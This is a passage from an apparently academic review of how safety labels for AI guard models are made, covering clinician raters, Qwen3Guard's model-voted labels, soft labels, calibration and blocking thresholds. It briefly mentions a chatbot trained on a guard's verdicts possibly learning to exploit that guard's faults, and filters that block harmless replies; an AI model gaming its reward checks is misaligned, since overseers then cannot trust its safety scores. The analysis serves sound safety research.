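
Defenders of expert labels can also argue that a filter needs only a coarse verdict, which may be more reliable than a score on a fine scale. In a related task, Flathers and colleagues' coders reached an alpha of 0.84 when they judged whether a chatbot had advised against a treatment, but 0.61 when they chose among four possible stances. The coders were judging what an answer recommended, not whether it was safe.

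Coarser labels do not help when the cutoff falls between two experts' standards. With a passing score of 3 for boundaries, Rater A would pass nearly every reply and Rater C would fail at least 92% of them, so Rater B would decide nearly every majority verdict. With a passing score of 2, nearly all the replies would pass and the dispute would disappear from the labels, although neither expert had changed their mind.

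Developers can instead ask experts to write the rules. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026) had two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology correct and finalize four rules for a filter. One requires a reply to include a crisis resource if the user is in crisis. The trainees labeled 94 user messages and agreed on this rule for 85% of them (kappa = 0.59). A procedure agreed in advance settled their differences on 52 of the messages. The team repeated the analysis with the second trainee's labels, and none of the conclusions changed direction.

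Lyu and colleagues also had to decide how the filter should handle messages when it was unclear whether the user was in crisis. Their default was to assume a crisis, which made the filter block more replies to borderline messages. They showed the trainees this drawback, and the trainees chose to keep the default. Clinical training helps people understand what a missed crisis could lead to, but it does not determine how many harmless conversations a filter should interrupt to avoid one.

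The dispute about disclaimers also involves a choice between risks. Jafari and colleagues point out that strict boundaries may reduce overreliance on chatbots but drive away people who have little other support, while looser ones may leave users confused about the chatbot's role. Patients, caregivers and peer supporters have their own knowledge of these harms and may weigh them differently. Even if the public accepts a panel of psychiatrists, the panel's expertise qualifies it better to describe these risks than to decide alone which ones users should bear.

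## Qwen3Guard: labels produced by language models

Clinicians' time is scarce, and even crowd workers are slow and expensive when a filter needs a million labeled examples, so many developers have language models do most of the labeling. One widely used example is Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models that the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2025. It comes in three sizes, the largest with 8 billion parameters, and supports 119 languages and dialects. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes where its labels came from.

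### From a policy to 1.19 million examples

The team began by writing a policy with nine categories, including violence, self-harm, copyright violation and attempts to jailbreak a model. Some are very broad. "Unethical acts" covers insults, stereotypes, extremism and much else. "Politically sensitive topics" covers deliberate falsehoods about governments, historical events or public figures, so a person or a model has to decide which claims are false.

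The policy's three severity levels are "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe". "Controversial" applies to content whose harmfulness depends on context or on the application. An operator can run the filter in strict mode, which treats controversial messages as unsafe, or in loose mode, which treats them as safe.

The training set has 1.19 million examples. Some have human labels, but the team does not say what share. Language models wrote many of the prompts, often in pairs such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the classifier would not learn to treat the word "make" as a sign of danger. Chatbots with safety training rarely produce harmful replies, so the team used a model without that training to generate them.

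Several Qwen models then voted on the unlabeled examples, and the team combined the votes using a small set of human-labeled examples as a reference. The resulting labels had an F1 score above 0.9 on a human-labeled validation set, which still allows many errors at this scale. In a set of one million examples, half of them unsafe, an F1 score of 0.9 could mean that 50,000 unsafe examples were labeled safe and 50,000 safe examples were labeled unsafe.

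The errors may also be systematic. All the models that voted came from one developer, and voting cannot reveal a mistake that they share. Another Qwen model translated the original examples into 15 more languages. The team checked the quality of the translations, but the translated examples probably kept their original labels. If so, a judgment about a message in one language was applied to its translations in the others. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the labels carry cultural assumptions and that Qwen3Guard may not account for regional norms.

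### How an example becomes "controversial"

Few examples in the data were labeled "controversial", so the team had to construct more. They had noticed that a classifier's strictness depends on its mix of training examples. When they doubled the proportion of safe examples in a balanced training set, the classifier started to pass some borderline messages that it had previously flagged. They used this effect as follows:

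1. Split the training data into two halves, A and B.
2. Train two classifiers on half A, one with extra safe examples and the other with extra unsafe ones.
3. Have both classify every example in half B. Where they conflict, label the example "controversial".
4. Swap the halves and repeat.

Zhao and colleagues write that the classifier trained on extra safe examples is the strict one and tends to answer "unsafe", which seems to contradict their observation that safe examples make a classifier more permissive. They may have swapped the two names. A swap wouldn't change which examples become controversial, since a conflict in either direction counts, but it would mislead a developer who wanted to build only a strict or only a loose classifier.

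A rough calculation suggests that this method picks out borderline messages. The team does not report the ratios it used, so suppose that one classifier is trained on twice the original ratio of safe to unsafe examples, and the other on half. Under the standard correction for base rates, the first classifier halves the odds that a message is unsafe and the second doubles them. With a cutoff of 50%, they give different labels only to messages that a classifier trained on the original mix would rate as 33% to 67% likely to be unsafe.

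"Controversial" therefore marks messages whose classification depends on the training mix, and these may not be the messages people disagree about. In the earlier example with groups A and B, panels of three raters called the message unsafe 27% of the time. A classifier calibrated to those verdicts would score it 0.27, and a second classifier that doubled the odds would score it only 0.43. Both would call the message safe, so it would not be labeled controversial, although 90% of group B objects to it. Conversely, a message in unfamiliar slang might be labeled controversial even if everyone who understands it agrees about it. The "Needs Caution" label in Aegis2.0 is different because human raters chose it.

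On RTP-LX, a multilingual test of toxic prompts, switching the 8-billion-parameter model from strict to loose mode lowers its F1 score (on a scale of 0 to 100) from 88.9 to 77.4 in Spanish, but from 88.4 to 43.5 in Arabic. The amount of training data does not explain the gap, since the training set contains more Arabic than Spanish. Arabic speakers may be more divided about these prompts, but the method cannot show whether they are. Either way, an operator who chooses loose mode would loosen the filter much more for Arabic speakers than for Spanish speakers.

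After adding the "controversial" labels, Zhao and colleagues used models trained on one half of the data to revise the labels in the other half, with a larger Qwen model as the teacher. This raised average F1 scores by 0.5 to 1.1 points. They describe the revisions as removing annotation errors, but the method cannot distinguish mistaken labels from defensible minority judgments.

### Strict and loose benchmarks

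The third label does help with the practical problem that the builders of public benchmarks applied different standards. The table gives the 8-billion-parameter model's F1 scores on English prompts.

| Benchmark | Controversial prompts count as unsafe | Controversial prompts count as safe |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation set | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
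| Aegis2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 |
| WildGuard's test set | 88.9 | 85.6 |
| Average of all seven benchmarks | 86.2 | 86.3 |

In strict mode, the same classifier looks mediocre on OpenAI's set and excellent on Aegis. In loose mode, it does better on OpenAI's set than on Aegis. Zhao and colleagues suggest that some benchmark builders let borderline prompts through because they trust the chatbot to answer safely, while others want to stop a risky prompt before the chatbot sees it. Standards differed less for replies than for prompts.

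The team's headline average of 90.0 for English prompts uses Qwen3Guard's better mode for each benchmark. Either mode alone averages about 86, slightly below the 87.0 for PolyGuard, the best earlier model in the comparison, which the team scored in only one mode. The headline figure therefore favors Qwen3Guard when comparing classifiers, though an operator could reasonably pick a mode to suit a policy it knows in advance. Qwen3Guard's lead on English replies is more secure, since strict mode alone averages 83.6, against 79.9 for the best earlier model.

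Labels made by one model can also affect how other models are trained. Zhao and colleagues used Qwen3Guard's verdicts as a reward to train a chatbot to give safer answers. They graded the result with WildGuard and a large Qwen model instead of Qwen3Guard, since the chatbot might have learned to exploit Qwen3Guard's faults. When the trained chatbot answered without step-by-step reasoning, WildGuard rated 98% of its replies safe, while the Qwen model rated only 87% safe. The Qwen model was not fully independent of Qwen3Guard, because a closely related version had helped label Qwen3Guard's training data.

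### Keeping the pattern of votes

*SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer dataset that preserves more of the disagreement between models. It contains 1.5 million examples of images, users' requests about them, and chatbots' replies. Three guard models judged the requests and replies. Qwen3Guard can give three answers, while GuardReasoner-VL and Llama Guard 4 can each give two, so there are 12 possible combinations of answers.

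The team ran the three judges on examples from two existing datasets, BeaverTails-V and SPA-VL, and measured how often examples with each pattern carried the label "unsafe". They then grouped patterns with similar rates into five levels.

| Level | Requests labeled unsafe | Replies labeled unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe core (all judges say "safe") | 2.7% | 6.6% |
| Safe-leaning, disputed | 21.1% | 29.8% |
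| Boundary, uncertain | 55.8% | 48.5% |
| Unsafe-leaning, disputed | 84.7% | 76.9% |
| Unsafe core (all judges say "unsafe") | 96.5% | 96.6% |

A majority vote would have merged these levels into two. Measuring the patterns also avoids treating the judges as equally reliable. On requests from BeaverTails-V, Llama Guard 4 had an F1 score of 42.5, compared with 87.5 for GuardReasoner-VL, so their "safe" labels should not carry equal weight. The Dawid-Skene method also weights the judges, but it assumes that they err independently. Wang and colleagues don't need this assumption because they count how often each whole pattern goes with an "unsafe" label.

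The percentages are calibrated to verdicts rather than raters, so a rate of 55.8% does not show how people would have split on any one request. Some of the disagreement arises because Qwen3Guard reads only text, while the other two judges can see the image. If a user asks "How do I use this?" beneath a photo of a weapon, the judges may disagree only because Qwen3Guard cannot see the weapon. To label the images, the team used two GPT models and discarded any image on which they disagreed, which removed the contested cases.

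People checked the levels on small samples. Five people assigned levels to 600 examples, and their most common answer matched the dataset's level 52.5% of the time and was within one level 83.8% of the time. In a separate test, people compared pairs of examples and picked the one with the higher level as riskier in 80% of pairs two or more levels apart, but in only 62% of pairs one level apart. The five levels seem good enough to put messages in rough order of risk, but a difference of one level gives a filter's operator only weak evidence that one message is riskier than another.

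A guard model trained on the dataset can also predict how each of the three judges would label a message, and its largest version matched 81% to 90% of their labels. It is a rater-level model whose raters are other companies' filters. An operator could use it to see which of the three developers' standards a message would violate, but those standards may reflect users' views poorly.

### Disagreement on BeaverTails

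Oesterling and colleagues measured how much a label depends on which language model produces it. On BeaverTails, any two of their five models gave different labels to 10% to 20% of the examples, even when both models came from the same developer.

BeaverTails' original labels came from people. Each answer has a single "safe" or "unsafe" label, along with categories of harm. Oesterling and colleagues cite the dataset as an example of the usual practice of settling disagreement by majority vote. They add that it provides no detailed guidelines for raters, so anyone who relabels it has to guess at the standard.

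They estimate that 3,000 to 6,000 BeaverTails labels could change if different people had rated the examples. They apply the models' rate of disagreement to human raters because people disagreed more than models did in earlier studies. But two majorities can agree more often than two individuals. If every rater had a 10% chance of giving the minority answer on every example, two raters would disagree on 18% of examples, while two panels of three would reach different majorities on only about 5%. If all the disagreement instead came from examples on which people split evenly, majorities would change as often as individual ratings. The number of unstable labels depends on which of these cases is closer to the truth, and that can't be determined from the single labels in BeaverTails.

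### Models compared with human raters

DICES has enough ratings per conversation for a better comparison. Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024), in *Annotation alignment*, asked GPT-4 to rate the 350 conversations in DICES and compared its ratings with the share of 112 people who had called each reply unsafe. GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with that share, compared with 0.51 for the median person, so GPT-4 matched the group's opinion better than most of its members did. The average of three randomly chosen people matched it better still, at 0.72, so replacing a small panel with GPT-4 would have made the labels less representative of the group.

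GPT-4 labeled 27 conversations safe that most crowd raters called unsafe. In 17 of these, the chatbot had given harmless-looking advice on a medical, legal, financial or personal question. GPT-4 also flagged 21 conversations that most raters called safe, usually because the chatbot had said something biased or had responded neutrally to a hateful remark. These disagreements seem to reflect different standards, and a revised prompt might remove some of them.

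Movva and colleagues found no significant difference in how well GPT-4 matched the ratings of ten groups defined by race and gender, but the groups were too small to rule out important differences. People within a group often varied as much as the whole pool did. GPT-4 also failed to predict which conversations Black, Asian or Latine raters would find more unsafe than white raters did, so a developer could not have used it in place of raters from those groups.

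Newer models have not clearly solved this problem. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test of whether a model can replace a typical human rater. Over many random draws, the test takes three people's ratings of each item, replaces one with the model's, and measures how much the panel's agreement changes. A model passes if the results show, at the 5% significance level, that the swap does not increase disagreement by more than 10%.

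Omar and colleagues tried eleven language models on DICES-350, and four passed with their best prompt: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and open-weight Gemma-3-12B. When they ran the test separately within 13 demographic groups, only Gemma-3-12B passed in all of them. The other three failed among Latine raters, which did not show up in the test on the whole pool.

Both results need caution. Chance-corrected human agreement on DICES-350 was only 0.20, so the margin would allow a 40% drop, to 0.12. The team also tried models with up to five kinds of prompt and counted only the best result, which made the test easier to pass. A failure, however, means only that the evidence was too weak to show the model was an adequate substitute. Prabhakaran and colleagues found hints that Latine raters agree with one another more than with outsiders, and greater agreement within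 a group makes the test harder to pass.

Agreement between models and people varies widely in other studies. In *MME-Safety* (2026), GPT-4o matched the human majority on levels of harm with a kappa of 0.90. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), models and people reached a kappa of 0.74 on whether final replies were unsafe, and severity scores from models and people correlated slightly better than those from two people, though on only 80 examples. Kappa was about 0.64 for GPT-4o in *IndicSafe* (2026), which tests South Asian languages. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) reports raw agreement of 62% to 71%, and below 60% on self-harm for every model. The tasks differ too much for these figures to be ranked, but the low agreement on self-harm is unsurprising given how much psychiatrists disagreed about similar replies.

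Agreement can also rise because the human raters have seen the models' answers. For *AICompanionBench* (2026), one trained rater and six language models sorted conversations into nine categories, with a kappa of 0.59 between the rater and the models. The rater then reviewed the labels using the models' predictions as a reference, and the revised labels became the gold labels. Some of the changes may well have corrected mistakes. But any similar model will now score better on this benchmark, partly because the rater's labels moved closer to the models' predictions.

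Telling a model to answer as different people can produce a set of personas that looks diverse but doesn't represent those people. *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (2025) tested this approach on a dataset of abuse directed at chatbots. Only two of the eight invented personas, both white women, resembled any of the human raters. Classifiers trained on the personas' labels generally did worse when tested on people's labels.

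### Guard models that still use people

Some guard models from 2026 still depend on human raters. Bielik Guard relies on them most heavily, with Polish-language labels from more than 1,500 volunteers. RouteGuard divides the work between models and people. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) relabeled 32,460 examples from nine existing datasets, including BeaverTails and Aegis2.0, under one list of 15 harms. Three models, one each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, judged every example. The team accepted the answer if all three gave the same verdict and named the same harms. Human raters settled the remaining 12,327 examples using strict definitions and sample cases.

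Using models from three developers reduces the risk of shared errors that comes with a vote among Qwen models. It also saves money, because people had to judge only 38% of the examples. That share overstates how often the models disagreed about safety, because two models could both label an example unsafe but assign it to different categories of harm. As released, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard matched 76% of the safe and unsafe labels. After Mo and colleagues retrained it on their newly labeled data, it matched 89%.

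A weakness of this division of labor is that people review only the examples on which the models disagree, and may themselves disagree about different ones. When all three models agreed, nobody reviewed the label in this process, although the team describes the whole benchmark as human-annotated. Three current models would probably also agree on "safe" for a few of the 27 DICES conversations that GPT-4 passed but most raters called unsafe. A developer could estimate how often this happens by having people judge a random sample of the unanimous cases.

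## Soft labels: training a classifier on the spread of votes

When the people or language models labeling an example disagree, the developer has to decide what label to train on. Most developers use the majority vote. Jigsaw and the makers of Bielik Guard instead trained their classifiers on the share of raters who objected to each example.

### What the classifier learns to output

A classifier learns by adjusting its scores to reduce a penalty, usually cross-entropy. Suppose it gives a message the score q. If a rater votes "unsafe", the penalty is −log q, which is small when q is close to 1. If the rater votes "safe", the penalty is −log(1 − q). When a share p of raters votes "unsafe", the average over all the votes is

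average penalty = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

Training directly on p, the share of raters who call a message unsafe, uses the same formula, so the two methods have the same target. The average penalty is lowest when the classifier's score q equals p, because the slope of the penalty curve, (q − p) / (q(1 − q)), is zero only at that point. If 34% of raters call a message unsafe, the average penalty is 0.64 at a score of 0.34, 0.69 at 0.5 and 1.05 at 0.05.

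A majority label replaces p with 0 or 1. For this message the label is 0, so the penalty keeps falling as the score approaches 0.

Majority labels do not completely erase disagreement. A classifier gives similar messages similar scores, so when small panels reach different verdicts on similar messages, its scores fall in between. *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model* (2024) found on three toxicity datasets that models trained on single labels were less confident where raters disagreed. Soft labels therefore have to improve on a model that has already learned some of the disagreement indirectly.

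### Two experiments with different baselines

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) compared soft labels with majority labels on three tasks. In ChaosNLI, raters decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In POPQUORN they rate politeness, and in CIFAR-10H they name the object in a small, blurry picture. The team used 1,103 of the CIFAR-10H pictures, chosen to include many that raters disagreed on.

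The team kept a large pretrained model fixed and trained only a small classifier on top of it, ten times for each kind of label. The table shows how often the classifier matched the majority and how far its predictions were from the raters' vote shares, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two are identical.

| Dataset | Votes per item | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, soft labels | Distance from raters, majority labels | Distance from raters, soft labels |
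|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 100 | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| POPQUORN | 6.7 | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |
| CIFAR-10H (selected) | 50 | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |

Soft labels brought the predictions closer to the raters' votes on all three tasks, but improved accuracy only on ChaosNLI. The distance between predictions and votes fell by 32% on the picture task and by 13% and 16% on the other two, an average of about 20%. The paper's abstract gives the average as 32%, which is the figure for the picture task alone.

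Singh and colleagues also checked whether the classifier was less certain about items that divided raters more. On ChaosNLI, soft labels raised the correlation from 0.13 to 0.28, which is still weak. Kohli retrained a whole language model on the same dataset and reached 0.49 with majority labels and 0.64 with soft ones. Kohli's model had already learned the task from other data, which seems to have mattered more than the choice of labels.

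The comparison with majority labels leaves out label smoothing, which needs no extra votes. It moves every hard label a fixed distance toward even odds, for example from 1 to 0.9. Kohli tried five strengths of smoothing. The best one reduced the distance from the raters from 0.226 to 0.175, while soft labels reduced it to 0.136. More than half of the improvement from soft labels thus came from making the model less confident about everything. But smoothing did not help the model identify which items were contested. The model's correlation with disagreement stayed between 0.45 and 0.49 at every strength.

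In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) asked whether a classifier needs to be trained on the vote shares. They trained an image classifier from scratch on 80% of the 10,000 pictures in CIFAR-10H and tested it on the rest. One version learned from the shares, and another from a single vote per picture, redrawn on each pass through the data, so that a picture 60% of people called a cat was labeled "cat" on about 60% of passes.

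| Training target | Average penalty against raters' shares | Accuracy | Correlation between model's uncertainty and raters' disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.728 | 85.7% | 0.29 |
| Smoothed majority label | 0.626 | 85.9% | 0.21 |
| Share of votes | 0.510 | 86.9% | 0.39 |
| One vote, redrawn on each pass | 0.505 | 87.0% | 0.39 |

The last two rows are statistically indistinguishable, as expected from the arithmetic. Using single votes only adds noise during training. For a yes-or-no label, the extra variance is 1 − p² − (1 − p)², which is zero when raters agree and highest when they split evenly.

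Both papers find that majority labels work worse, but they give different reasons. Singh and colleagues argue that a model that outputs probabilities should be trained on probabilities. In Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's experiment, hard labels worked as well as soft ones as long as they were drawn from all the votes. Discarding the minority's votes is what hurts performance, whatever form the remaining labels take. Redrawing the votes also matters, since the penalty rose to 0.669 when the team kept each drawn vote for 50 passes before replacing it.

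They also conflict on sparse data. Singh and colleagues recommend soft labels even with about seven votes per item, based on the POPQUORN result. When Gheibi and Ghazizadeh simulated 5, 10, 25 and 50 votes per picture, three ways of training on single votes all beat soft labels at every number of votes. With five votes, the penalty was 0.560 for redrawn votes and 0.586 for soft labels. This does not contradict the POPQUORN result, because Singh and colleagues compared soft labels only with majority labels.

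The advantage of single votes is also uncertain. It rests on five training runs per setting, and none of the twelve comparisons remains significant after correction for multiple testing. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh attribute the advantage to vote shares being unreliable when votes are few. If that were the whole explanation, the advantage should shrink as votes are added, but it was slightly larger with 50 votes than with five.

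Training on single votes would be convenient for developers of guard models. Many guard models are language models that answer "safe" or "unsafe" in words, so a developer could train one on a different rater's answer at each pass through the data without changing anything else. Neither experiment used a model of this kind.

### Evidence from safety data

Kohli ran the most relevant test, using the 990 chatbot conversations in the larger part of DICES and a classifier with no earlier training on safety. After training on majority labels, the distance between the classifier's predictions and the raters' votes was 0.323. Training on soft labels based on 58 votes per conversation reduced that distance to 0.054 and raised the correlation between the classifier's uncertainty and the raters' disagreement from 0.44 to 0.77.

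Most of the first improvement needed very few votes.

| Votes per conversation | Share of the improvement in distance | Share of the improvement in spotting disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% | 62% |
| 10 | 96% | 83% |
| 20 | 97% | 90% |

Three votes are a rough measure of opinion on one conversation, but the errors partly cancel out when a model learns from hundreds of conversations. Developers who already collect three votes and discard the minority vote may therefore benefit from keeping it. Identifying which messages are contested takes more votes, and a filter must be able to do this if it sends those messages to human reviewers.

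Kohli calls the DICES test exploratory. The main experiments always used votes from the full pool to decide when to stop training, so a project that really had only three votes per item would probably gain less. The DICES conversations were also meant to provoke the chatbot, and ChaosNLI uses sentence pairs chosen because an earlier panel had nearly split on them. On ordinary traffic, where raters mostly agree, soft and hard labels are nearly the same, so the average benefit should be smaller.

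Results on toxicity are mixed. In Jigsaw's early test on Wikipedia comments, training on vote shares clearly improved the ranking of comments. On HateXplain, Muhumuza and colleagues found no gain in accuracy and only a modest drop in misplaced confidence. *Crowd-Calibrator* (2024) combined HateXplain with another hate-speech dataset that has one to five votes per post, and replaced raw vote shares with a softmax of the vote counts. One "hateful" vote out of one becomes a target of 0.73, three out of three 0.95, and five out of five 0.99, so one person's vote counts for less than a unanimous panel's.

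Work on other subjects suggests that human soft labels help calibration more than accuracy. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) found this after separating the effect of relabeling a dataset from the effect of keeping the spread of the new votes.

Researchers also run a competition on the problem, called Learning with Disagreements. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports that 15 teams entered the latest edition, which covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and inference. It had no safety data, although the 2023 edition had included hate speech and misogyny. Teams could predict the vote shares, each rater's vote, or both. The three best teams overall predicted individual votes first and added them up to get the shares.

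The margins were modest. On the irony dataset, where raters made a yes-or-no judgment, the winner's predicted shares were off by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for a baseline that predicted the same shares for every item. A team that used no information about the raters tied for first place on that dataset.

These experiments show that soft labels make a classifier's scores match the raters' votes more closely. None of them used a deployed filter, so it is still unknown whether soft labels lead to fewer harmful replies or fewer needless refusals for chatbot users.

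### Two kinds of calibration

Suppose a filter gives each of 1,000 messages a score of 0.6, and 60% of raters call each one unsafe. The filter is perfectly calibrated to the raters. But if the majority label counts as the correct answer, all 1,000 messages are unsafe, so the filter's "unsafe" predictions are all correct even though its confidence is only 60%. The standard measure of calibration, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy. Here it is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, a very poor result.

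Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) make this argument in general terms in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* and test it on part of ChaosNLI. They scored a hypothetical perfect predictor that output the exact share of raters who chose each label. Its calibration error was 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary language model trained on single labels.

Temperature scaling, a common fix for overconfidence, divides all of a model's raw outputs by one number chosen to fit the data. It cut the ordinary model's calibration error from 0.14 to 0.03, but the model's average distance from the raters' shares, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. The model made fewer very bad predictions but also fewer nearly exact ones. A developer who checked only calibration error, the standard measure, would wrongly conclude that the scores had become trustworthy for individual messages.

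Kohli's results on ChaosNLI show the same conflict between two trained models. Lower numbers are better.

| Model trained on | Calibration error against majority labels | Calibration error against raters' shares |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 0.036 | 0.090 |
| Soft labels | 0.098 | 0.031 |

Each model performs better on the standard it was trained for. Majority labels are the right reference for some filters. If an operator's policy is to do whatever a panel of three moderators would decide, the operator needs to know the probability of that decision, and a score calibrated to verdicts provides it. Baan and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that majority labels are the wrong reference wherever people inherently disagree.

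Predicting the share of raters who would object is still more flexible than predicting the majority's verdict. If a filter correctly predicts that 34% of raters would object to a message, its users can calculate what a panel of three, five or fifty would probably decide. They can't recover that percentage from a score of 0, which means only that most raters in the whole pool would call the message safe.

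### Scoring against individual raters

Calibration concerns what scores mean, and a related problem affects the accuracy figures that developers publish. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) objects that even papers proposing new ways to learn from disagreement mostly test those methods against hard labels.

In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) measured how much testing against aggregated labels overstates the performance of toxicity classifiers. They used ROC AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one. On the Civil Comments data that Jigsaw released for its public competition, the best published model scored 0.95 against aggregated labels but 0.73 against individual raters' labels.

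The two numbers describe different models. The 0.73 is the score of a hypothetical classifier that reproduces every majority verdict and would therefore score 1.0 on the usual test. Gordon and colleagues also trained a real model, whose score fell from 0.973 to 0.726.

They corrected the vote counts because raters contradict themselves. In about 100,000 cases in the dataset, a rater saw the same comment again. Where 55% to 60% of raters had called a comment toxic, a rater's two answers differed 29% of the time, which implies that each answer had about an 18% chance of differing from the rater's usual opinion. Removing the estimated errors turns a 60–40 split into roughly 65–35. Without this correction the imaginary classifier would score 0.70, and with a different way of estimating the errors, 0.81. The size of the fall is therefore uncertain, but it is large on any of these estimates. On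 a task with clear answers, deciding which meaning of a word a sentence uses, the equivalent classifier still agreed with 99.7% of individual opinions.

They also found that only 49% of individual judgments that a comment was toxic were about comments the majority called toxic. A filter that matched the majority's verdict on every comment would therefore contradict the other 51% of those judgments.

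Gordon and colleagues describe these results as the highest that any classifier could reach. That is wrong for ROC AUC, because their hypothetical classifier gives only two scores. For example, in a dataset made up of three equally large sets of comments that 0%, 40% and 80% of raters call toxic, a classifier that outputs the majority label has a ROC AUC of 0.78 against individual raters. A classifier that outputs the share of raters who call each comment toxic has a ROC AUC of 0.87, because it ranks the 40% comments above the 0% comments.

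Their broader point also applies to soft labels. A platform must still either remove a comment or leave it up, and even a model that predicts the split perfectly cannot make both sides agree with the decision. If 34% of people object to a message, the platform has to go against either their judgment or that of the other 66%.

### Choosing the threshold

The operator can at least choose between these errors deliberately. Let h be the probability that a message is harmful, M the cost of letting a harmful message through and B the cost of blocking a harmless one. Passing the message has an expected cost of h × M, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − h) × B. Blocking is cheaper when

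h > B / (B + M)

The right-hand side is the threshold, which is 0.5 if the two errors are equally bad and 0.2 if a missed harm is four times as bad as a wrong block. For a message with h = 0.34, blocking is right if a missed harm is at least 0.66 / 0.34, or about 1.9, times as bad as a wrong block.

The formula can also be used in reverse to find the relative weight a threshold gives to each kind of error. Jigsaw's advice to remove training text only at 0.9 or above makes sense if wrongly removing a text is nine times as bad as keeping a toxic one. Majority labels draw the line at half the votes, which treats the two errors as equally bad before the operator has any say. An operator who believes a missed suicide threat is twenty times worse than a needless interruption needs to distinguish messages that 5% of raters flag from messages that nobody flags, but both get the same majority label.

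Careless raters are a serious problem at such low thresholds because they can make the filter block harmless messages. If one rater in ten answers at random, a message that every attentive rater calls safe will still get 5% unsafe votes on average. The same carelessness would barely matter at a threshold of 0.5.

### A share of raters is not a chance of harm

The formula in the calculation above needs the probability of harm, but the filter outputs the share of raters who object. The calculation treated the two as equal.

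Some safety questions have a factual answer, such as whether a dosage is dangerous. Suppose 34 out of 100 raters flag an answer that recommends a dosage. If the danger is hard to spot, so that raters flag 30% of dangerous answers and 2% of harmless ones, then 34 flags make it almost certain that the answer is dangerous. If raters are nervous about the whole subject and flag 90% of dangerous answers and 30% of harmless ones, the same 34 flags make it almost certain that the answer is harmless. An operator can't distinguish these cases from the share of flags alone, and would also need to know how raters behave on answers whose danger is already established.

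In other cases raters disagree about values, and there may be no hidden fact for the probability to describe. A share of 0.34 then means about a third of people consider the message harmful. The threshold formula can still be useful if M is the harm to each person who objects and B the harm to each person who does not, but it now adds up the interests of different people.

If each of 30 messages harms a third of readers, the formula gives the same answer whether the harm falls on readers at random or on the same third every time, because the total is the same. In the first case, every reader can expect about ten harms. In the second, a third of readers suffer all 30 each and the rest suffer none, which is much harder to defend to the people harmed. The formula also assumes that every objection is equally serious. Gordon and colleagues suggest weighting errors separately for each rater, which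 would require asking raters how much they mind as well as whether they object.

Singh and colleagues go furthest in the other direction and call the distribution of votes the ground truth. This is reasonable for predicting how raters will vote, but it is too strong as a claim about harm because, as Xu and Jurgens warn, observed disagreement can mix differences of perspective with confusion and fatigue. A soft label combines the effects of all three without distinguishing them.

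A soft label also reflects the make-up of the rater pool. In the DICES conversation about "the lynching tree", a filter that blocks at 0.5 would block the chatbot's reply if trained on the Black raters' votes and allow it if trained on the White raters' votes. Each version could be perfectly calibrated to its own raters. The 0.34 in the example of groups A and B depends on recruiting four times as many people from A. A soft label built from the verdicts of several guard models would represent only those models.

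The usual tests cannot reveal this dependence on the rater pool. Kohli checked the main results against 20 raters per item whose votes were not used in training. Soft labels still did better, but those raters came from the same crowd as the other 80. In the 2025 competition, every rater in the test data had also appeared in the training data. Collecting more votes from the same pool would only give a more precise estimate of how that pool votes.

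## PluriHarms: predicting harm judgments from groups and from individuals

A soft label records how raters split, but not how each one voted. A developer who could predict individual votes would know which users are likely to object to a reply, and could adjust the filter for each of them. The predictions could be based on traits such as age or politics, or on each person's past judgments. *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark with both kinds of information.

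### Borderline prompts and detailed profiles

The team wanted prompts that people would disagree about. They took 5,692 prompts from an existing safety benchmark and had a DeepSeek model write 11 versions of each, from completely benign to unambiguously harmful. In the set about illegal guns, for example, the mildest version asks about the legal steps to buy a firearm, and the middle one asks whether "private sales" are really untraceable. A search algorithm then picked 150 prompts from more than 62,000 candidates. The selection covered many kinds of harm, with a target of 84% from the middle of the range.

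One hundred people in the United States each rated all 150 prompts. For each prompt, they imagined that an AI assistant had given a helpful and accurate answer, then scored the harm from 0 (asking about the weather in Seattle) to 100 (asking how to traffic children across borders). The team excluded eight other people who failed attention checks.

Raters also described themselves in unusual detail. Li and colleagues used 10 demographic characteristics, including education, politics, religion and experience of online abuse. Longer questionnaires covered moral views, life values, empathy, imagination and familiarity with AI, and the team condensed the answers into three psychological factors.

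### What explains the ratings

Li and colleagues estimated how well prompt features and raters' traits explained the variation in the 15,000 ratings. Prompt features, such as the type of harmful act and the values at stake, explained about 27% of it. Raters' traits explained about 2%, or 7% when the model could also use combinations of traits. Models that used both prompt features and traits explained about 30%.

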